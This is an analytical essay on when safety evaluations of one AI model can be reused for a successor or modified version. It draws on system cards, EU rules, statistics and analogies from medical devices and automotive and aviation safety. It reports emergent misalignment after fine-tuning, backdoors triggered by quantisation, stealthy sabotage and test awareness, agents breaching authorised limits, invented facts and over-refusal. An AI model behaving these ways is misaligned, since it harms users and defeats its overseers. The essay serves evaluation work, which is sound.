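If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it had left out. At the pace of Google's recent Flash releases, a model may be the current version for less than six months. Other parts of the Code can require faster action. A developer must update its report within a reasonable time once something materially undermines the case for a model, and must restrict or withdraw the model if necessary when its risks are no longer acceptable. Six months is reasonable if the reference model lost its status on a technicality, but much too long if that model turned out to be dangerous.

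### Tests that Google and Anthropic still ran

Google and Anthropic both publish such arguments under their own safety frameworks. In December 2025, Google relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results for the most severe risks when assessing Gemini 3 Flash, because Flash was less capable. Flash was also built on Pro, which is another reason to expect them to behave alike. Google DeepMind still ran automated tests for harmful replies, checked Flash against its child-safety requirements and had specialist teams search for weaknesses by hand. In those tests, it compared Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the previous model in the cheaper line. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results would have been unsuitable for assessing the most severe risks, because Gemini 3 Flash outperformed that model on a range of benchmarks.

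Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the report on Gemini 3.6 Flash for the model's architecture, training data and safety policies. But Google ran new tests for the most severe risks, which was necessary because 3.7 Flash was clearly stronger than 3.6 Flash. It scored 65.3% on a test of long programming tasks, up from 48.6%, and 14.9% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, up from 5.4%.

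In the new tests, 3.7 Flash reached Google's alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google sets these thresholds below the critical levels to serve as a warning. Some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both weapons scenarios, though the average scores were modest and the model needed expert guidance on certain details. A month later, Google relied on these results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because 3.7 Flash was already so close to the critical levels, even a small gain in these domains could have been important.

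Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses two other models as references. It compares Opus 5's overall capability and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) with those of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. For biological weapons and the automation of AI research, it compares Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5, which marked the frontier of Anthropic's capabilities.

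Anthropic ran only automated tests of Opus 5 for chemical and biological risks because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. It left out attacks by human experts and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. Yet Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of practical virology, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Opus 5 also matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in every version of a task about whether modified virus shells would assemble. Under the Code, a developer with such results would have to argue that the gains were minor and did not materially increase the risk.

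The company's main evidence that Mythos 5 is nevertheless stronger is a small experiment. The models had to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project and design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two attempts. In one it delivered 17 unranked designs and stopped trying to distinguish the two targets, and in the other it delivered nothing. According to Anthropic, it got stuck checking its own work.

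Three runs provide little evidence about which model is better. If the models were equally good and exactly one run succeeded, the chance that it was the Mythos 5 run would be one in three. Anthropic's argument gets some support from an RNA design task, where Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure after both models received graded examples of earlier attempts. But Opus 5's excessive checking is a weakness in how it works, and a determined user might get around it by dividing the project into shorter tasks. The argument is also partly circular, because Anthropic skipped the human trials on the grounds that Opus 5 was no stronger, and those trials could have helped test that claim.

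The cyber comparison is much better because Anthropic tested Opus 5 directly. On ExploitBench, models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos 5 produced 132 complete attacks, Opus 5 produced 99, and Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, produced 2. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran further cyber tests. Anthropic and the institute also ran new alignment tests, so the comparison with Fable 5 supplements that evidence.

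### Whether a weaker model is a safer one

A developer that cites a stronger model's results assumes that a model with lower capability scores poses no greater risk. This assumption is most convincing for misuse that requires skill. Someone who wants to build a weapon supplies the intent and turns to the model for knowledge. If the stronger model lacked the knowledge to help, a model with lower scores will lack it too, provided that the scores measure the relevant knowledge.

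If the reference model was acceptable only because of its safeguards, the argument must also show that the new model has safeguards at least as good, however low it scores. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic's reason is that such searches help programmers secure their own software, whereas attackers more often search compiled programs. This may be right, but it can't be confirmed or refuted from benchmark scores.

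Price can also matter. Suppose a strong model succeeds at some attack in 20% of attempts, and a weaker model succeeds in 5% but costs a tenth as much. An attacker can then make ten attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the strong model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This applies to tasks such as finding software flaws, where failed attempts waste little time or money and a success is easy to recognise, but hardly to growing a pathogen, where each failure may waste weeks of laboratory work.

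Capability scores are a much poorer guide to propensities such as deception. A model needs little skill to claim that it ran a test it had skipped. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but invented facts slightly more often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases where Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Yet it cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested. A single capability ranking would not have predicted these faults or the improvement.

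A less capable model can do less damage if it behaves badly, because it is worse at carrying out a harmful plan and hiding it. Anthropic measured this ability with tests of secret sabotage. Opus 5 avoided detection more often than some recent models but less often than the earlier Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash was about as stealthy as the older Gemini 3.1 Pro but had better situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of its own circumstances. It could tell when it was in a test, though it could not get around the restrictions. So a new model can match its reference in one skill relevant to deception and exceed it in another.

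The Code requires developers to consider propensities, but only known differences count against a model unless there are other reasonable grounds for concern. A developer that has never measured how often its new model deceives people won't know of any difference from the earlier model. An evaluator should therefore ask for new propensity tests even when a capability comparison is sound.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a version number can't replace those tests. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Later in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An assessor might have accepted the earlier model's alignment results for GPT-6.1 Astra because the step from 6 to 6.1 looks small. Without published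 figures for both models, an outsider cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra had the same problem, but OpenAI found it by testing the new model.

### How large an increase a test can miss

Suppose the new model and its reference each answer 70% of 500 questions correctly, and the two sets of questions are separate random samples. The models look equal, but both scores are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is

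√(0.7 × 0.3/500 + 0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is 1.645 times as large, which is about 4.8 points. The new model could be almost 5 points better than the reference, and the evaluator would have no strong evidence against it.

Medical researchers handle this problem with non-inferiority testing. A company with a cheaper drug may only need to show that the drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. For dangerous capabilities, the concern is that the new model is more capable than the earlier one, so the developer has to show that the upper bound on the increase is below the margin.

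An ordinary significance test puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a model passes unless there is evidence of an increase. A developer can make such evidence unlikely by asking very few questions. With 50 questions per model, an increase of 15 points would still be possible. In a non-inferiority test, a model fails if it is asked too few questions.

The number of questions depends on the margin δ and on the power, which is the chance that a model truly equal to the reference will pass. For a power of 80%, each model has to answer

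n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.84)²/δ²

questions, where p is the proportion that both models answer correctly. With p = 0.7 and a margin of 2 points, n is about 6,500. A truly weaker model needs fewer. If the new model is really 2 points below the reference, about 1,650 questions each are enough, so it helps to choose a reference that is clearly stronger.

Giving both models the same questions also helps, because neither can get an easier set by chance. The uncertainty then comes only from the questions that only one model gets right. Let D be the share of such questions. For two models with equal scores, the upper bound on the increase is 1.645 × √(D/n), and D replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula for the required number of questions.

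| Share of questions on which the models differ | Increase not excluded with 500 questions | Questions needed to exclude 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (equivalent to separate samples) | 4.8 points | 6,500 |
| 30% | 4.0 points | 4,600 |
| 20% | 3.3 points | 3,100 |
| 10% | 2.3 points | 1,500 |
| 5% | 1.6 points | 800 |

Developers usually have paired data already, because they give each model the same benchmark. Their public reports mostly contain only overall percentages, though, so a reader who sees two scores of 70% can't tell whether the models differed on 5% of the questions or on 40%. An evaluator should ask for each model's result on every question. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and averaging several attempts per question reduces that part of the uncertainty.

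Requiring the model to pass on every relevant benchmark makes the task harder. If a model equal to its reference has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent comparisons, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. To restore the overall chance to 80%, the developer would need about 2.2 times as many questions on each benchmark. The developer might be tempted to shorten the list of relevant benchmarks instead, so it should settle the list before seeing any scores.

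Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, on which Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. The company calls the two scores "statistically indistinguishable", which is correct, but Opus 5 could still be considerably ahead. A rough calculation from the published intervals, assuming independent errors, puts the upper bound on its lead at about 6 points. The bound may be lower because the models probably took many of the same tests.

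Someone who understands the danger has to set the margin before the tests by deciding how large an increase would be acceptable, because it cannot be calculated from statistics. Two more points on a virology test may be harmless, or they may come from questions about the one laboratory step at which amateurs used to fail.

### Chains of predecessors in medical devices

For half a century, American regulators have let manufacturers of new medical devices rely on comparisons with earlier ones. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer's data must show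 that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A cleared device can serve as a predicate for another, so clearances form chains. Many chains start with products sold before May 1976, when the present law took effect, and most of those products never had a systematic review. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government, concluded in 2011 that clearance generally did not establish that a device was safe and effective.

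Small differences can add up when each new model relies on the results of the one before it. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predecessors of an artificial hip that its manufacturer recalled in 2010, and found 95 devices going back more than five decades. A comparison with an immediate predecessor could look reasonable even though the final design had little in common with the oldest devices.

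Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, counted 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. In 80 of them, the FDA had cleared the device through its 510(k) equivalence procedure, and in 21 it had approved the device through a stricter procedure. The equivalence procedure therefore lets some dangerous products through, but these counts don't show that cleared devices fail more often, because the FDA clears far more devices than it approves through the stricter procedure.

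In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious kind of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall as devices with other predicates. Product type may explain some of the difference, since a risky kind of implant is likely to have risky predecessors and risky successors. Still, a recall does not automatically stop a device from serving as a predicate, so a known fault can remain in the chain of predicates.

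*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices and Their 510(k) Predicate Networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) examined clearances from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without any AI. The AI's task also changed frequently along the chains of predicates, especially in radiology. The study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself, so the chains were a reason for concern but not yet evidence of widespread harm.

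Small permitted increases can add up when each model is compared only with its predecessor. If each model may score 2 points more than the last, the tenth successor may score 20 points more than the original, even though every step was within the margin. Statisticians call this biocreep in drug trials, where each new treatment may be slightly worse than the last. Comparing every new version with the same fully assessed reference keeps the total increase within 2 points.

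The Code mostly achieves this. Suppose a developer fully assesses model A and then releases model B as similarly safe. Model C can't rely on B unless B has also completed the full assessment. The text doesn't make entirely clear whether a model counts as fully assessed if it skipped only the outside evaluation, from which it was exempt. The better reading is that it doesn't, because the European Commission requires a developer whose reference model loses its status to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment. If it did, B could serve as the reference for C, and the chain would continue.

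Models from before July 2025 resemble medical devices from before 1976, since the Code accepts them as references without a full assessment. They should do less damage as references than the old devices did as predicates, because the Code allows a new model only minor gains in capability over its reference, whereas the FDA lets a new device improve on its predicate. A model from early 2025 is therefore of little use as a reference for a frontier model in late 2026, though it may still serve for a small, cheap one. A reference also loses its status if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable, which is stricter than the American rule on recalled predicates.

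A fixed reference for the severe risks does not prevent gradual decline in other areas. Google compares each Flash model's everyday safety with that of an earlier Flash model. Google DeepMind reports that unsafe replies to text prompts rose by 1.17 percentage points from Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash, and unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 points. Google describes the two models as similar and says its reviewers found that the failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. But ten such steps would add almost 12 points to the rate of unsafe replies. Readers can't add up the changes from successive reports, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns that the results are not directly comparable. Google could show any decline by running the current tests on the same old model each time it releases a new one.

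## Deciding whether a modified model keeps its results

A developer may change a model it has already assessed by training it a little further, compressing it to save memory, connecting it to new tools or letting it compute for longer before answering. The original then serves as the reference model, and the transfer argument is that the change has not affected the results in question. This argument can fail even for small changes, because the developer knows what it changed but may not know the effects.

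### Further training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of the work they want it to do. A model's general knowledge usually survives light fine-tuning, but its safety training may not. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful ones did.

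In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. A copy trained on secure code did not behave this way.

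The best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20%, comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards for their interesting results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 models that anyone can download. GPT-4o's misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their main benchmark and by 23.1 on a test of deception. They trained the downloadable models twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once.

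The training data matter too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which insecure code had no such effect on Qwen3-32B, but medical training data led to a misalignment rate of about 42%. Even harmless data may cause misalignment. *Position* (2026) describes a model that gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.88%) after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences. After fine-tuning on scatological preferences, the figure was 47 of 1,039 (4.52%). Another study had found 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code. These rates are hard to interpret without the same model's rate before fine-tuning, because a grader may flag a few answers from any model.

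A single rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour it covers. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and invented facts. Models with nearly the same overall rate differed widely in which behaviours had become more common. A company that offers medical information would worry far more about invented facts than about abusive language, though both could produce the same rate.

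The quickest check is to ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, including requests it ought to refuse and many open questions unrelated to the training data. If 6% of answers are misaligned, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Researchers often train a control copy on the same prompts with harmless answers, which shows whether the content of the data caused the misalignment. The comparison with the original model matters more for approval, because the harm to users is the same whatever caused it.

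Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. An evaluator with access to the model's internals might use these predictions to decide which questions to ask first.

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping training early, because their models learned the programming task before they became misaligned. In the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, the last safe version had learned 93% of the task on average. But they counted a version as safe if it was not significantly worse than the control, and a small sample makes that test easier to pass. Under hostile prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained one.

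Other remedies have a similar weakness. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three remedies reduced misalignment, but it still reappeared in certain contexts, some of them harmless. An evaluator should therefore also try prompts that resemble the training data in format or subject.

### Compression

Developers compress models mainly by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, or by pruning, which removes some parameters. They usually justify the compressed model by showing that its average benchmark score has barely changed.

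*Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) shows why a similar score is a weak reason to keep a modified model's earlier results. Compressed models often scored about as well as the originals, but some correct answers had become wrong and a similar number of wrong ones had become correct. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and compression changes 40 answers in each direction. The score is still 70%, but if a hospital had checked and approved 50 of the original's correct answers, it should expect about three to be wrong now. The compressed models also did worse than the originals on questions that required a free-form answer.

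The effect of compression on safety depends on the method. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues applied five compression methods to three models and examined eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as fairness and privacy. Quantising to 4 bits largely preserved these properties and sometimes improved ethics and fairness. Quantising to 3 bits or pruning half the parameters made the models significantly less trustworthy, and ordinary performance scores did not show the full decline.

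A hostile developer can train a model to behave normally at full precision and misbehave once someone quantises it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with models that, for example, wrote insecure code after quantisation. An evaluator should therefore test the exact file that users will run.

The evaluator should give the original and modified models the same prompts, then count the answers and refusals that changed as well as comparing the totals. Running the original twice shows how many answers change by chance. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability usually still holds after compression, since compression is unlikely to add one. But the compressed model will be cheaper to run, so an attacker can afford more attempts.

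### A new scaffold or new tools

A new scaffold leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it can change what the model can do and what it encounters. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles email and recurring tasks, and often delegates work to other agents. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows which of Astra's results the company kept for dots and which tests it repeated.

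OpenAI kept Astra's dangerous-capability ratings, which are Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons. It gives no separate capability results for dots in either domain. New results could not have raised the cyberattack rating, because Critical is the top level. For biology there is still a level above High, and an agent that works for a long time and divides a project among helpers might do better than Astra did in the original tests.

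The company did repeat several tests of behaviour. In simulated office work, dots showed severe misalignment in 0.84% of cases, slightly less than Astra did in the coding agent Codex. Dots had their own instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaffold. The safety filters that dots share with Astra's other products blocked 92% of requests for exploit development in both scaffolds.

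Because dots read incoming email, OpenAI sent them 16,600 malicious messages over 100 test runs. None of the attacks succeeded, but by the rule of three, an attack could still succeed in up to about 3% of such runs.

In a new test, Dots breached the limits on what they were allowed to do more often in longer runs, a problem that short tasks would have missed. Each run had a first task, several related ones and a final one, and the limits often changed without announcement. With five tasks in between, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate breach, and with ten, 19.7% did. No run contained a severe breach. If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would have raised the rate to only about 14%, so the risk per task may grow as the work goes on.

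When a model gets a new scaffold, an evaluator can start by running a sample of the old tasks on both the old and new versions. The evaluator can then lengthen the tasks and check whether failures increase faster than task length. Each new tool also needs its own tests, since a model that previously could not send email has no record of sending it responsibly.

### More computation per answer

A model can get better at a task without new parameters or tools if it makes several attempts and keeps the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

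1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An assessor who ran the task only a few times might conclude that the model could hardly do it.

The 64% figure depends on the user or the software always recognising the successful attempt, which is much easier with an attack on a program than with a laboratory plan. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model often fails the same task repeatedly for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level cyber tasks 66.7% of the time with one attempt and 90.5% with five. If every task had carried the same 66.7% chance, at least one of five independent attempts would have succeeded 99.6% of the time.

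More time can also help. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announces a later family of models, includes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It succeeded in 24.9% of cases with a two-hour limit and in 33.7% with a six-hour limit. On a different cybersecurity test, four agents working in parallel scored 74.3%, and one agent scored 71.2%.

Behaviour may be less sensitive to computation than capability is. When OpenAI varied Astra's simulated time limit from four minutes to a year, the share of runs in which it kept doing something a warning had prohibited stayed between 15.0% and 17.2%. This result covers only one model, and Astra spent less simulated time on the tasks at the longest limit.

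OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes testing safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which most users have, and capabilities at the highest. The safety results fairly represent typical use, but anyone relying on them at higher settings should repeat a sample of the tests there.

For capabilities, the best quick check is to plot the score against the amount of computation. OpenAI's system card for the preview of GPT-5.6 reports such curves instead of single scores. If the curve has flattened, the old result will probably hold with somewhat more computation. GPT-5.5's scores in the institute's cyber tests were still rising at the highest limits, up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, so they are only a lower bound on what the model can do.

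### The dispute over OpenAI's Pro versions

OpenAI also offers Pro versions of its models, which do more computation in parallel. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5's Pro version as the same model in a different setting. OpenAI considered the ordinary model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not repeat those tests. It did measure Pro's biological capabilities, because the ordinary model was already close to the High threshold.

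OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without publishing safety results for it. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means state of the art), a post by Parv Mahajan and a colleague, objected to this and to the same omission for GPT-5.2 Pro. They had noticed the latter omission after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary version. Without tools, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. For GPT-5.4 Pro, they compared published scores with those of two rivals.

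| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |

GPT-5.4 Pro led on four of the five benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on the first, and the models may have used different tools in the tests that allowed them. None of these benchmarks measures danger directly. The table also leaves out the ordinary GPT-5.4, so evaluators cannot use it to work out how much the Pro setting added, which they need to know before relying on the ordinary model's results.

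The authors later added a correction saying that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, that other people had already noticed it, and that Pro was probably the ordinary model with a scaffold on top. A reader replied that Pro seems to use the same parameters as the ordinary model and to select the best of several lines of reasoning. The reader thought OpenAI's position was that a model found safe even with a malicious scaffold must also be safe with OpenAI's own. The authors kept their recommendations because the complete system is more capable than the model alone and outsiders cannot verify whether OpenAI should have tested it.

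The ordinary model's results can stand for the modified model if the ordinary model was tested with equally good scaffolds and as much computation. OpenAI describes its capability results for GPT-5.5 as a lower bound that longer runs or different scaffolds might exceed. Shared parameters are a good reason to expect similar knowledge and habits, but they can't show how much the parallel computation adds.

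OpenAI again uses the ordinary GPT-5.5 model's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the Pro setting could materially affect the risk. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The Pro setting therefore raised the score about five times as much as the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 did. On questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats, Pro scored 81.67%, just above the experts' 80%, while the ordinary model scored below the experts.

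These differences did not change GPT-5.5's rating, because OpenAI already treated it as High in biology. The company investigates further if the biochemistry score jumps by 30% between models, measured in percentage points. Pro's increase of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 was well below that limit, but it was a 27% increase relative to GPT-5.4's score. An evaluator needs to know whether such a limit refers to percentage points or relative change.

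The strong-proxy argument is riskiest when the ordinary model is just below a threshold, because the gain from the Pro setting could then put the system over the threshold. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5, which was near the High threshold in biology, by taking the precaution of treating the ordinary model as High. The argument may matter again soon, since The Next Web (2026) reports that paying customers will get a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra.

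### When a change calls for a new assessment

Nobody can fully reassess a model after every change, so regulators have tried to define which changes matter. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a model provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ when it does not. The Commission calls the one-third criterion indicative and acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it.

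The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour changes. Schreiber and Goldstein made their models misaligned by fine-tuning them on 5,400 examples. If these averaged 500 tokens, that is 2.7 million tokens, compared with the roughly 15 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V3.1. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning needed only about one five-millionth of the original computation. Compression needs little or no training, and adding new tools or allowing extra attempts needs none. Computation is still easy to count and has some connection with capability, and a company that trains a model with a third more computation could well teach it something dangerous.

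The guideline determines who has legal duties, and a much lower limit would burden many small companies whose changes are harmless. But falling below the limit is not evidence that a modified model's old results still hold. The limit also does not apply to the original developer, because the Commission regards that developer's later training as part of the same model's life. For the most capable models, the Code of Practice covers some of these changes. It lists further training, new tools and more computation per answer among the developments that may require an updated report.

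Since December 2022, American law has allowed the manufacturer of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including their combined effect.

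Suppose a program detects bleeding on brain scans, and its manufacturer expects to retrain it for new brands of scanner. The plan might require the retrained version to find at least 95% of bleeds in a reserved set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer can release the new version under the plan only if it passes. Training the program to detect tumours as well would be outside the plan and generally need a new submission. The plan should also provide for new test scans from time to time, because repeatedly retraining the program and testing it on the same scans would gradually tune it to them.

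The law also limits gradual drift. If another manufacturer later uses the device as a predicate, it must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan.

The developer of a language model could write a similar plan for quantising the model to 4 bits or adding a calendar tool, with limits on how many refusals may change. Fine-tuning is harder to plan for because the developer has to anticipate what could go wrong. A developer who trained a model on insecure code would probably test whether its programs were secure, but would be unlikely to think of testing what it said it would do with humanity. The plan would therefore have to include tests of behaviour that the change was not meant to affect.

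## Reusing a component assessed elsewhere

An integrator is a company that buys a component and builds it into a larger product. It wants to rely on the supplier's assessment of the component without repeating it. However, it may have only the supplier's documents, whereas a company that modifies its own model still has the original and the people who tested it.

Such an assessment supports a conditional promise, which Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues express as a contract in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. Under the contract, a component guarantees certain behaviour if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. Suppose the shuttle company buys a brake controller. The supplier guarantees full braking pressure within 0.2 seconds of a command, provided that the supply voltage stays between 9 and 16 volts. These figures are again fictitious.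 At 8 volts the controller may still work, but the supplier's tests give no reason to expect it. The voltage range is one of the component assumptions, which every product reusing the component has to meet.

Some guarantees about a component should hold in every product the supplier has in mind, while others depend on the particular product. Šljivo and colleagues record the two kinds separately, and demonstrate this with a program that moves a lifting arm to a preset position in two construction machines. An algorithm's accuracy may depend on the machine's physical properties, so an integrator can't simply copy an accuracy figure from one machine to the other. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the component, and parts that each meet their guarantees can still interact badly.

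### Parts for an unknown car

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a component that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle will contain it. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, gives microcontrollers and communication software as examples. The supplier assumes a plausible set of safety requirements and develops the component to meet them. It lists those requirements in a safety manual, along with its assumptions about how integrators will use the component.

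The integrator can reuse the supplier's safety case and the tests behind it, up to the level of rigour for which the supplier developed the component. It must derive the safety requirements of its own vehicle and check that they match those the supplier assumed. It must also confirm the assumptions of use. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chipmaker Microchip, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of them. If something doesn't match, the integrator needs an additional safety measure or a different component. If the vehicle or the component later changes, the integrator must analyse the effects, because a change to either can create a mismatch.

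A generic component usually contains functions that a particular car doesn't need. ISO 26262 allows them if the integrator can ensure that they stay inactive. ZVEI points out that removing the code creates a special version for one project, which no longer benefits from the component's use in others.

An independent assessor judges whether the finished development complies with ISO 26262. The standard is not a legal condition for approving a car, though most supply contracts require it. According to ZVEI, assessors had no established qualification scheme in 2020, and the industry relied on their experience and reputation.

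### Aircraft software with an acceptance letter

In American aviation, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), itself decides whether software is reusable. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) sets out a voluntary procedure, which the agency still lists as active. For each objective of DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, the developer claims full, partial or no credit and states its assumptions and the work left for the integrator. The FAA issues an acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that contains the component.

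Later integrators can use the letter without another FAA review of the component's data, as long as the component is unchanged, stays within the letter's limits and raises no new concerns. They still have to test the component with their own hardware and software, including its timing, memory use and response to invalid inputs. They can lose credit just by using a different compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, if the component's developer assumed the compiler would stay the same.

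The letter does not cover changed versions of the component. The companies involved must trace what the change affects, repeat the relevant tests and obtain a new acceptance as part of a project. The FAA gives some figures for changes that could affect safety, such as one that leaves less than 5% of the memory or less than 10% of the processing time free.

The developer also keeps a list of all companies that use the component and shares reports of in-service problems with them. A mandatory safety order against one aircraft system may end the component's reusable status everywhere, whereas a recalled medical device can remain a predicate.

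### Years of service as evidence

A component may have no suitable safety assessment but a long record of working well. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, allow companies to use such a record as evidence that the component is safe.

The integrator can count a component's operating history only if it was properly recorded. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) requires, among other things, the hours in use, the firmware versions and failure data that separate dangerous failures from safe ones. The integrator must also show that the old application is clearly comparable to the new one. Where conditions differ, IEC 61508 calls for analysis and tests to show that hidden design faults are unlikely enough. For existing software in less demanding safety functions, a supplement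 published by the IEC (2016) extends the comparison to hardware, compiler settings, configuration and interfaces. After a firmware update, the earlier hours count only if the company can show that the change doesn't invalidate them.

The number of hours can be very large. For a safety function that works continuously, the second-highest level in IEC 61508 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. By the rule of three, a company needs about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure to support that limit with 95% confidence. A thousand units running day and night would take almost three and a half years. ISO 26262 accepts 70% confidence but demands fewer than one incident per billion hours at its strictest level. The number of hours without an incident is then

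−ln(0.3) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.2 billion

which a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate in three years.

Both calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. Software fails when an input reaches a fault that was there from the start, so a billion hours of operation without that input provide no evidence about the fault.

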